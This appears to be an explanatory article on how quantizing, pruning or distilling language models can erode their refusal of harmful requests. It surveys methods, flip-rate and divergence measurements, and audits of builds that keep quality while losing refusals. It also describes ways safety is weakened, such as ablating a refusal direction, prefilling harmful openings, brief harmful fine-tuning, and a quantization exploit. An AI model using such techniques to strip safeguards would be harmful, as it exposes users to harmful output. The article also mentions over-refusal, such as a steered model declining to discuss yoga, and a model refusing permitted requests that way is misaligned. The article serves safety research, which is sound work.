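# How compression can change the safety behaviour of language models, and what it would take to certify that it has not

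## How language models are compressed, and which behaviour counts as safety

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) measured the 16-bit file of even a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at roughly 15 GiB, and larger models soon become too big for a single graphics card. People who run models on their own hardware therefore mostly run compressed copies. The most common form of compression is quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits by rounding each one to one of a small set of values.

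So people often run a different model from the one the developer tested for safety. The uncompressed model is the *original*. A *build* is one compressed copy, defined by the original and the method, settings and software used to compress it. One original can have dozens of builds, many of them made by third parties. *Llamas on the Web* (Levine, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counted 177,691 models on the sharing site Hugging Face in May 2026 in just one format, GGUF, which the popular program llama.cpp uses. Some users quantize the original on their own machines instead of downloading a ready-made build, and *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can exploit this.

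People who compress a model tend to check that it still answers well. The page for *Kimi K2.6 MXFP4*, a compressed build of a large Chinese model, lists the rounding method, block size and tool version, and reports 89.05% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, against 89.62% for the official release. The comparison is useful, but such exams don't test whether the model refuses harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) describes the temptation to treat stable quality scores as evidence that safety is unchanged too.

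### Rounding a block of weights

Suppose four weights, 0.70, 0.31, -0.12 and 0.04, are stored in 4 bits each. Four bits can encode sixteen integers, from -8 to 7. Dividing the largest weight, 0.70, by the largest integer, 7, gives a step of 0.1, which is the distance between neighbouring permitted values. Dividing every weight by the step and rounding gives the integers 7, 3, -1 and 0. The file stores these integers and the step, which engineers call the scale. When the model runs, the software multiplies each integer by the scale and gets 0.70, 0.30, -0.10 and 0. No weight has changed by more than half a step.

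Now suppose the first weight were 7.0. The step would become 1.0, and the other three weights, though unchanged, would all round to zero because they share a scale with an outlier, a value much larger than its neighbours.

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write the general rule for *N* bits as

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

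where Δ is the step. (Their formula divides by 8 at four bits where the example divides by 7, a matter of convention.) One more bit roughly halves the step, and in the usual approximation, which Kurt sets out, that cuts the variance of the rounding error to about a quarter.

Keeping the blocks, or groups, small limits the effect of outliers, because one large weight then reduces the resolution of fewer others. The simpler GGUF formats give every 32 weights their own scale, and Lin and colleagues use groups of 128. Some formats also store an offset, which helps when the weights in a block do not centre on zero. Smaller groups reduce error but make the file larger, because they require more scales and offsets.

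### What each method minimizes

Round-to-nearest uses only the procedure just described. It makes each weight's error as small as the step allows, regardless of how the weight is used. A layer multiplies each weight by an input, so an error of 0.04 in a weight matters far more where the input is usually large.

GPTQ, the method of Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, looks at the layer's output instead. Someone runs a small sample of ordinary text, the calibration text, through the original and records the inputs **X** that reach each layer. GPTQ then searches for rounded weights **Ŵ** that keep

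$$\lVert \mathbf{W}\mathbf{X} - \widehat{\mathbf{W}}\mathbf{X} \rVert_2^2$$

small. It rounds one column of weights at a time and, after each, shifts the columns still waiting so as to cancel the error. If two inputs were always equal, for instance, a loss of 0.01 in one weight would vanish once the other gained 0.01.

AWQ is also designed to preserve the layer's output, but it does this by protecting the weights that multiply large inputs. It multiplies those weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. In the block above, doubling 0.04 gives 0.08, which rounds to 0.1. Halving the input makes this equivalent to a weight of 0.05, so the error falls from 0.04 to 0.01. The step size doesn't change because 0.70 is still the largest weight. In a 3-bit test on the model OPT-6.7B, Lin and colleagues doubled the weights in the 1% of channels with the largest activations,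 the numbers passed between layers. This lowered perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92, compared with 10.86 for the original model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better.

The GGUF k-quants, which dominate home use, need no calibration text. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed the algorithm from its source code because, as Levine and colleagues remark, its designers never set out their decisions explicitly. The software takes 256 weights at a time, splits them into 8 or 16 sub-blocks, and tries slightly different scales and offsets for each sub-block to find the pair with the lowest squared rounding error. It counts errors on some weights, typically the large ones, more heavily. Then it quantizes the scales too. A name such as Q4_K_M means a k-quant of about four bits in its "medium" variant, which keeps some layers at higher precision.

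Floating-point formats space their permitted values closely near zero and more widely further out. The 4-bit format MXFP4 has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction, and about 32 values share an 8-bit scale, according to *What's MXFP4?* (2025). This gives 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight, the figure in OpenAI's *gpt oss* documentation. The 8-bit formats have two common layouts, one with more range and the other with more precision. A format does not specify how weights are converted to it, so a build can use plain rounding to produce MXFP4 weights, as the Kimi K2.6 build does, or a more careful method.

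One careful method is quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights during training so that the model learns to work with the rounded values. It uses the same objective as the training stage in which it is applied. OpenAI post-trained its open gpt-oss models with most of their weights in MXFP4, and NVIDIA reports that Kimi K3 had quantization-aware training from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, reported every benchmark result for its earlier K2 Thinking model at 4-bit precision. In such cases, the released model can be the same one that was tested, unless someone later converts it to another format.

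Rounding can also happen while the model runs, in the KV cache. This cache stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens, which the model uses to produce the next one, and it takes up most of the memory in long conversations. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) explain in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* that the cached values can share one scale per layer, token, channel (a single coordinate of the vectors) or group of channels. Outliers are a problem here too, because a few channels have a far wider range than the rest and increase the rounding step for every value that shares their scale. Rounding the cache does not change the weight file, so two people with the same file can be running different builds.

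None of the standard post-training objectives contains a term for refusal. Quantization-aware training is a partial exception, since refusals count there if the training data include them. Round-to-nearest and the k-quants look only at the weights, so no prompt affects the result. For methods that use calibration text, such as GPTQ and AWQ, that text determines which outputs the method tries to preserve. *QDA* (2026) notes in its overview of current methods that generic text is the default. If the text holds no harmful requests, the objective does not count the activations that such requests produce. Even ordinary accuracy follows the objective only loosely. *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026) compares two calibration sets under GPTQ on six models. With the newer set, the layer error rose in five cases, yet accuracy improved in three. The comparison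 measured error on text from the older set's source, which favours the older set, but it still shows that a lower layer error need not mean a better model.

Two other kinds of compression, pruning and distillation, change more than precision. Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole parts of the network, such as neurons or layers. It is closely related to quantization. GPTQ descends from a pruning method, and rounding 0.04 to 0 in the example has the same effect as pruning that weight. Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. OpenAI used it on a large scale for gpt-oss, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*. The student is trained only on the teacher's replies to a set of prompts, so if that set contains no harmful requests, the student has no refusals to imitate.

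### How a model comes to refuse

A model trained only on internet text does not consistently refuse harmful requests. Developers train it to refuse them afterwards, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, including refusals. Preference training then makes it more likely to give replies that people or a reward model rate more highly. The main variants are reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Some newer methods train a model to reason over written safety principles before it answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's use of *safe completions* in GPT-5. This method rewards replies for being both safe and helpful, so the model may give partial help where an older one would have refused.

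Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly affects the opening words of a reply. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Base models, which had received no safety training, also mostly completed a refusal once it was started for them. Forcing their replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B.

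Conversely, when the researchers started the safety-trained models off with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to more than half. Along harmful answers, the next-token probabilities of the trained and base models differed mainly at the first few positions. The researchers attribute this to the training data, because people rarely write examples that start to comply and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal rarely begins a harmful answer that reinforcement learning could penalize it for continuing.

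This suggests that whether a compressed model still refuses depends largely on one or two early token choices. If rounding changes the probabilities enough to replace "I" with "Sure", the model may go on to comply. Qi and colleagues did not test quantization, but they showed that six steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. Because rounding, unlike fine-tuning, does not push the weights in a chosen direction, this result shows only that refusal can be fragile.

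The account also fits older chat models better than current ones. According to *First Token Matters* (2026), models that write out their reasoning first tend to open with a word like "Okay" whether or not they go on to refuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which many poorly aligned reasoning models recognized a harmful prompt and leaned towards refusal for most of their reasoning, then lost that tendency near its last tokens. The fragile point may therefore come much later in the text. Training can also spread the effect over more of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged method that suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training at positions 20 to 100.

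Inside the network, refusal seems to be similarly concentrated. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction **r** in the space of activations. To test whether it matters, they removed the component along it from every activation **x**:

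$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}$$

where **r̂** is **r** scaled to length one. In all 13 models they tried, with up to 72 billion parameters, this made refusals of harmful requests much rarer. Adding **r** produced refusals of harmless ones. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the ground that yoga can be dangerous.

Later work has complicated this account without overturning it. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes studies that found families of directions able to control refusal, and a separate direction for recognizing harm, so a model can classify a request as harmful and still comply. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eleven kinds of non-compliance, including replies to incomplete or impossible requests, and found them clearly distinct.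 But pushing activations along any of the eleven had much the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together.

Compression methods such as GPTQ add up squared error over all of a layer's outputs, which often have thousands of dimensions, and the refusal direction is only one direction in that space. The total error can therefore be small even when the error along the refusal direction is large compared with the signal there. This need not happen, because if rounding error spreads evenly, only a small fraction of it falls along any one direction. The outcome depends on how strong the refusal signal was before compression, which has to be measured for each model.

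### Tests and judges

The basic measurement is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Researchers take the requests from published sets such as AdvBench (520 prompts), HarmBench (320 in the version Xu and colleagues used), HEx-PHI (330 in Qi and colleagues' experiments) and JailbreakBench (100). MultiJail supplies harmful requests in several languages.

A model that refused every request would score perfectly on all of these, so careful studies also measure over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. The usual test is XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes many harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to kill a computer process. The standard test of truthfulness is TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, a model scores by giving more probability to the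 true answers than to the false ones. Bias tests vary the social group that a question mentions, or leave out the fact needed to answer it, and count how often the model relies on a stereotype. Compression could change any one of these measures without changing the others.

Researchers have thousands of free-text replies to label, so they need a faster method than human reading. The crudest method is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues did this, but because phrase matching does not measure whether a reply is harmful or coherent, they added a second score from a *judge*, a model used to label replies. Their judge was Llama Guard 2, which is trained to detect harmful content. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4. Xu and colleagues used WildGuard and checked it against human labels, finding a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement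 expected by chance. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* used a second, stronger judge to relabel 11,470 replies and check whether its conclusions depended on the first judge.

If a judge makes the same mistakes on the original model and on the compressed build, much of the error cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. The comparison is less reliable when compression changes the kind of text being judged. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) includes a build of Gemma-7B-Instruct, made with an 8-bit method called SmoothQuant, that gave no unsafe replies to the English prompts of MultiJail, compared with 6.9% for the original. But the build gave no safe replies either; the judge marked 99.8% of its output as invalid. By its unsafe rate alone, it would have been the safest build in the table. A phrase matcher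 would probably have scored almost all of the same output as compliance, because it would have found no apologies.

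## Why accuracy and perplexity can stay level while answers change

Suppose a model answers 1,000 test questions and gets 700 right. After compression, 50 of the right answers become wrong and 50 of the wrong answers become right. Accuracy is still 70%, but 100 answers (10%) have changed. Each changed answer is a *flip*, a decision that differs between the original model and the compressed one.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared six quantization schemes with the 16-bit original on seven standard question sets. Accuracy changed by 0–2%, while up to 13.6% of the answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only GPTQ at 8 bits produced a negligible number of flips. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the MMLU count by 43%.

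Removing layers and pruning had the same effect, with flips rising steadily while MMLU accuracy barely moved. More answers flipped on harder tests. The 4-bit version of one scheme changed 8–16% of answers on MMLU but only 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. The scheme's 8-bit and 4-bit versions changed 12–30% of answers on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems.

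Balanced flips do not matter to a user who needs only a certain share of right answers. But Dutta and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the models' replies in 80 short conversations, and it graded the models with many flips noticeably lower than their originals.

### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

The balance is surprising because random damage should break more answers than it fixes. Right answers usually outnumber wrong ones, and on a four-option question, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right.

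Dutta and colleagues explain how accuracy can stay level while answers change using the *margin*, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choice. A small disturbance can swap the two choices only if the margin is small, and models tend to have smaller margins on the questions they get wrong. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B-chat had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

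At those rates, 35 of the right answers to the 1,000 questions above would become wrong, and about 40 of the wrong answers would change. If those 40 changed to one of the other three options at random, about 13 would become right. The real share is usually higher because the remaining options are not equally likely. If half became right, the model would gain 20 right answers and lose 35, and accuracy would fall by 1.5 points. So margins explain why gains and losses come close to balancing, but they don't guarantee an exact balance.

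Reward models, which score replies so that a system can choose between them, provide examples of both outcomes. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) quantized eight of them to 4 bits with four methods and compared their choices on 2,985 pairs of replies. Between 1.1% and 12.3% of the choices flipped, depending on the model and method. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one method turned 60 right choices wrong and 59 wrong choices right, so accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points. For the smallest Qwen model, plain rounding turned 258 right choices wrong and 110 wrong choices right, and accuracy fell by 4.96 points.

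Accuracy can stay level while answers change even on a large test set. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model that picks one answer from a fixed list, on 31,275 questions. Its Q4_K_M build changed 1,000 answers. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 went from wrong to right and 134 went from one wrong answer to another, so the number of correct answers fell by only six.

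Flips also make small changes in accuracy hard to detect, because each one adds noise to the difference. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapt a standard formula for the smallest accuracy change that a comparison on the same questions can reliably detect:

$$\delta^{*} \le (z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})\sqrt{\frac{\rho_d}{m}}$$

Here *m* is the number of questions, ρ_d is the share on which the original and the build disagree, and the two *z* values correspond to the tolerated rates of false alarms and missed effects. When these rates are 5% and 20%, as is common, the *z* values add up to 2.8. For 1,000 questions and 10% disagreement, the bound is 2.8 percentage points. A report that accuracy "did not change significantly" on such a test is therefore weak evidence even about accuracy.

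### What perplexity misses

Perplexity can also stay level while individual predictions change. To compute it, one averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token of a reference text, reverses the sign and raises *e* to the result. Because perplexity depends only on this average, a rise in one token's probability can offset a fall in another's.

Perplexity depends only on the average log-probability of a text's tokens, so changes to individual tokens can cancel out. For example, the original model might assign log-probabilities of −1 and −1 to a two-token text, while the compressed build assigns −0.5 and −1.5. Both averages are −1, so both perplexities are *e*, about 2.72, but the first token's probability has risen from 37% to 61% and the second's has fallen from 37% to 22%. In general, adding noise that averages zero to the log-probabilities leaves perplexity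 unchanged, however large the noise is.

Dutta and colleagues plotted the differences token by token on Wikipedia text for four quantization schemes and found that they looked roughly like symmetric noise. They present this as a good analogy rather than an exact description. It can't be exact for text sampled from the original model, because any change to the distribution lowers the expected log-probability of such text. Perplexity tests normally use text written by people, for which the average need not fall.

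### How divergence converts into changed tokens

Two measures avoid this cancellation by comparing the original's whole distribution over next tokens with the build's. Let *p_t(v)* be the probability that the original gives to token *v* at position *t*, and *q_t(v)* the build's probability after the same preceding text. Averaged over *T* positions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the total variation (TV) are

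$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} \bigl[\ln p_t(v) - \ln q_t(v)\bigr]\, p_t(v)$$

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} \lvert p_t(v)-q_t(v)\rvert$$

KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. Total variation at one position is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to the same set of tokens. Neither can be negative, so changes at different positions add up instead of cancelling.

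Suppose the original model opens a reply with "I" 50% of the time, "Sure" 45% and anything else 5%, and the compressed build changes these probabilities to 46%, 49% and 5%. The total variation distance is only 0.04 and the KL divergence about 0.003, but the most likely opening word has changed from "I" to "Sure".

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured how often this happens in 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The alterations included several kinds of rounding and pruning, layer removal, KV cache rounding and random noise added to the weights. Each copy and its original predicted every next token of the same text, so an early disagreement could not change later words.

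The number of flips per unit of total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. So an average total variation of 0.04 means that roughly 4% of the first-choice tokens have changed.

KL divergence converts less neatly, because flips grow with its square root. The reasoning has four steps.

1. A small disturbance moves each token's score (the number that the model turns into a probability) by an amount proportional to some size ε.
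2. The gap between the two leading scores also moves in proportion to ε. A flip happens when the gap was smaller than this movement and the movement favours the runner-up. If small gaps are spread fairly evenly, twice the movement reaches twice as many of them, so the number of flips is proportional to ε.
3. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and can't go below zero. It is therefore at the bottom of a smooth curve, where the slope is zero, and close to the bottom such a curve rises with ε².
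4. If flips grow with ε and KL grows with ε², flips grow with the square root of KL.

When a model is choosing between two equally likely tokens, shifting the gap between their scores by 0.1 gives a total variation of about 0.025 and a KL divergence of about 0.00125. Doubling the shift doubles the total variation to 0.05 but quadruples the KL divergence to 0.005.

This makes an improvement look larger when it is measured by KL divergence than by changed tokens. Felicio found that, compared with rounding after training, quantization-aware training of Gemma 3 models reduced KL divergence to between 0.29 and 0.57 of its value, but reduced the flip rate only to between 0.55 and 0.77 of its value.

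Estimating the share of tokens that change also requires multiplying the square root by a factor, which ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across 54 combinations of model and text. A KL divergence of 0.01 could therefore mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens had changed. Most of this variation arises because reports average KL over tokens before the root is taken. For example, two texts of 100 tokens could each have an average KL of 0.01. If every token in the first has a KL of 0.01, the average of the roots is 0.1. If one token in the second has a KL of 1 and the rest have zero, the average of the roots is 0.01, and there are far fewer places where a flip could occur. GSM8K resembles the second text because the model is nearly certain of most tokens in a worked solution.

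A reader can therefore use KL to rank builds of one model measured on one text, where it put only 0.2% of Felicio's pairs in the wrong order. Across different models and texts, it misordered 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation. These figures leave out pairs whose flip rates differed by less than 10%. The square-root rule also fails under severe compression. At 2 bits per weight, 94–100% of the tokens flipped, so the flip rate could hardly rise further.

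For the original model's second choice to overtake its first, the total variation at that position must be at least half the margin between them. If the original gives its first choice a probability of 0.50 and its second 0.20, the margin is 0.30. The probability that the first loses and the probability that the second gains must together cover that 0.30. Neither amount can exceed the total variation, so the total variation must be at least 0.15. Felicio proves this for any margin, but the resulting limit on the flip rate is loose, and the copies' flip rates were typically about 16% of it.

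There is no such proof that the ratio stays near one. That depends on builds disturbing the scores much as random noise would. In a further test on three new models, the ratio stayed in the earlier range for 37 of 38 builds made with real quantization software. On code, however, the median ratio across simulated alterations fell to 0.91 for one of those models.

### Which decisions change

If rounding does act like random noise, the chance of a flip follows from the margin. Shewale and colleagues assume that the build's margin equals the original's margin *m* plus bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ. Then

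$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\lvert m\rvert}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. A tie flips half the time, a margin of one σ about 16% of the time and a margin of two σ about 2%. In their reward models, 89–100% of the flips occurred at margins below two σ. With one common 4-bit method, the share of decisions in that range fell from 24.9% in a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 7.0% in an 8-billion-parameter one, which helps to explain why larger models flipped less.

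The formula is better at identifying which decisions are vulnerable than at predicting how many will flip. It overestimated the flip rate in all 30 reward-model settings, but underestimated it for one general chat model that Shewale and colleagues used as a judge, predicting 23.6% when the actual rate was 37.6%.

Researchers disagree about whether rounding also moves margins in a consistent direction. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland's summary, Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) argue that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size. Their fitted shrinkage predicted flip rates across 16 models with a median error of 1.0 percentage point. *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) tested this idea on Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among named options. A straight line relating old margins to new ones predicted the flip rate under rounding to within 1.1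 points, but margins fell by a roughly constant amount instead of shrinking in proportion to their size.

These accounts differ most for near-ties. Shrinkage alone would flip none of them, since multiplying a positive margin by 0.9 leaves it positive. Symmetric noise would flip about half, and a constant downward shift would flip more than half. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports flips in two diffusion language models, which fill in several positions of a text at once. Among choices with a margin below 0.1, quantization flipped 47% in one model and 51% in the other. Felicio likewise found that about half the shifts at fragile positions favoured the runner-up. Symmetric noise therefore fits the near-ties well in models that generate text. Laya may behave differently because it is a small model of another design, which Khan and Tiwari tested mostly on synthetic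 data.

Khan and Tiwari's experiment also shows how much the flip rate depends on the test material. Rounding Laya to 4 bits in groups changed 4.3% of its decisions on items like its training data, but 21.4% on public exam questions, where it performed close to chance. Total variation tracked the flips from rounding but not those from removing layers, so the ratio of one does not hold for every model and method.

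When a small-margin answer flips, it usually flips to the original model's second choice, so the resulting mistakes tend to be ones the original already made occasionally. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) tested agents, which are models that call software tools, and found that only 0.18% of the quantized agents' failures were new. One Gemma model already tended to invent plausible tool names, and 4-bit quantization made it do so more often. Testing the original repeatedly can therefore give some warning of what its builds will get wrong.

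### Flips that quantization did not cause

Some flips occur without any change to the weights. Computers round the result of each floating-point addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different total. That difference can change the answer when two options are nearly tied. The order of addition can depend on the engine (the program that runs the model), the kernels (the low-level routines that do the arithmetic) and how many requests the server processes together.

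Blagojevich and Sunderland measured these effects on 2,400 questions for Clef and a smaller version, Clef-flash. The table shows how many answers changed. The quantization rows compare each build with a 16-bit model in the same engine.

| What changed | Clef-flash (9B) | Clef (27B) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, three number formats | 0–20 | 0–22 |
| Engine, 16-bit | 6–8 | 13–16 |
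| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| 8-bit integers (Q8_0) | 21 | 25 |
| 8-bit floating point (FP8) | 51 | 39 |
| 4-bit k-quant (Q4_K_M) | 139 | 84 |
| 4-bit floating point (NVFP4) | 139 | 136 |

At 4 bits, quantization clearly changed more answers than any of the other sources. At 8 bits, the difference was sometimes too small to confirm. *Chinese Decision* (2026) found no difference across 1,200 decisions by a 4-billion-parameter model. Changing only the engine altered 0.83% of the answers, and so did changing only the precision.

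Running the original model in one engine and the compressed build in another therefore mixes the effect of compression with the effect of changing engines, and subtraction does not separate them. Clef-flash's FP8 build differed from the 16-bit model on 51 answers when both ran in the same engine, but on only 47 when the 16-bit model ran in a different one. Repeating a test once may not be enough. Across three starts of Clef's NVFP4 build, the three pairs of runs differed on 4, 22 and 22 answers.

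### From changed decisions to lost refusals

A flip count gives every decision the same weight. Replacing "large" with "big" counts as much as replacing "I" with "Sure" at the start of a reply to a harmful request. Even on ordinary accuracy, the effect of a flip varies widely. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B that produced the same KL divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same flip rate, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8.

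Counting changed tokens on a fixed text also misses the effect of those changes when a model writes freely. Each token the model writes becomes part of the text it continues from, so one changed token can alter the rest of the reply. A per-token average is therefore not enough to bound changes in whole replies.

Refusal tests also differ from exams because the original model usually gives the desired answer almost every time. If it refuses 980 of 1,000 harmful requests, compression can add at most 20 refusals but remove up to 980, so new refusals can offset few of the lost ones. Shewale and colleagues saw a similar imbalance when they gave reward models wrong but persuasive solutions to mathematics problems. In the models below 8 billion parameters, plain 4-bit rounding made 146 decisions worse and 54 better. They attribute this to the original models having made more right decisions than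 wrong ones, since each wrong decision was individually more likely to flip. Another quantizer produced the opposite imbalance on a second family of models.

The number of refusals a build loses depends on their margins. *QuantiBias* (2026) argues that safety training gives refusals of overtly harmful requests wide margins, so they survive rounding while less firmly trained behaviour changes. Under the noise formula, a refusal with a margin of four σ would flip only about three times in 100,000. But *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* found builds that lost many refusals while their quality scores held steady, so wide margins are not universal. Flip rates on Wikipedia text or exam questions cannot show how wide the refusal margins are, because those margins concern responses to harmful requests.

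## Benchmark audits of refusal in quantized models

Researchers have also compared refusal rates directly by giving the same harmful requests to original models and their quantized versions. The results range from no change to a drop of 68 percentage points in the refusal rate.

### Broad audits of trustworthiness

In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, one of the first such audits, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) compressed three 13-billion-parameter models (Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna) and scored them on eight dimensions, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. At 8 bits, no score fell by more than about 3 points out of 100. They also compressed Llama 2 Chat to 4 and 3 bits with GPTQ and AWQ. At 4 bits, no score fell by more than 5 points.

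The 3-bit GPTQ build lost about 8 points on MMLU but about 50 on toxicity. Despite instructions to avoid toxic content, it answered 80% of the toxicity prompts, compared with 10–60% for the higher-precision versions. On another test it stopped answering in the requested format. Hong and colleagues therefore suspect that it refused less because it had lost the general ability to follow instructions. The 3-bit AWQ build followed instructions better, and its largest loss was about 10 points, on fairness.

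Some scores improved after quantization. The 4-bit GPTQ model scored 76.3 on ethics, compared with 54.1 for the original, and refused fewer questions. These gains are hard to interpret because the study counts any answer outside the permitted set as a refusal, and a refusal counts as safe in the privacy tests but as a wrong answer in one robustness test. The 8-bit model looked fairer largely because it refused more than half of the fairness questions.

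Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 66 quantized variants of four models. They used six quantization methods and four safety benchmarks, including a human-curated set of 1,067 questions, and had people label 4,268 replies. No method was consistently the safest across models, precisions and benchmarks. Methods did best at the precision they were designed for, such as AWQ at 4 bits and AQLM at 2. Techniques that involve training, such as QLoRA, tended to be less safe than plain rounding after training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a similar assessment in *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models*, as groundwork for repairing the models' safety.

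*UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a newer audit, covers 30 reliability datasets and concentrates on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The quantized builds kept more than 97% of the originals' scores on knowledge tests. Von Rad and colleagues conclude from results across quantization, pruning and distillation that retained performance does not indicate preserved safety. Their safety score can also hide changes. It combines refusal of misuse, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals) and avoidance of over-refusal, each relative to the original. A build that refuses fewer requests of every kind loses on the first two and gains on the third, so its combined score may barely change.

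### Builds that keep their quality and lose refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, by Sahil Kadadekar, tests whether a good quality score can justify skipping the safety test. The audit covers six models: Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion, phi-2 and Mistral 7B. Kadadekar ran each at up to seven precision levels in GGUF, and added five AWQ and six GPTQ builds at 4 bits. The result is 51 combinations of model and format, which Kadadekar calls rows. Six are baselines for the other 45. Kadadekar tested every row on 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. The safety prompts came from AdvBench, TruthfulQA, a bias test and a set of jailbreaks.

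Kadadekar calls a row *hidden-danger* if its quality stays within 2 percentage points of the baseline, or improves, while refusal falls by at least 10 points. The quality measure in the published list is BERTScore, which uses a language model's representations to compare a reply's wording with a reference answer. Nine rows met the definition, with refusal losses of 12 to 68 points. A tenth row, the Q2_K build of Mistral 7B, missed it only because quality fell by 2.12 points. A team that tested safety only when quality looked doubtful would have approved the most extreme case, the GPTQ build of the smallest Llama, whose BERTScore rose by 8.49 points while its refusal rate fell by 68.18 points.

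| Format | Builds compared | Hidden-danger | Rejected after all checks | Largest change in refusal by the judge's labels (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 3 | 16.36 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.36 |

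Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds were hidden-danger rows, while none of the Q4_K_M builds were, although all three formats are nominally 4-bit. Two others of the 11, both builds of the smaller Qwen, lost both quality and refusals, which a quality test would have caught. The remaining two, both builds of the larger Qwen, had neither kind of failure.

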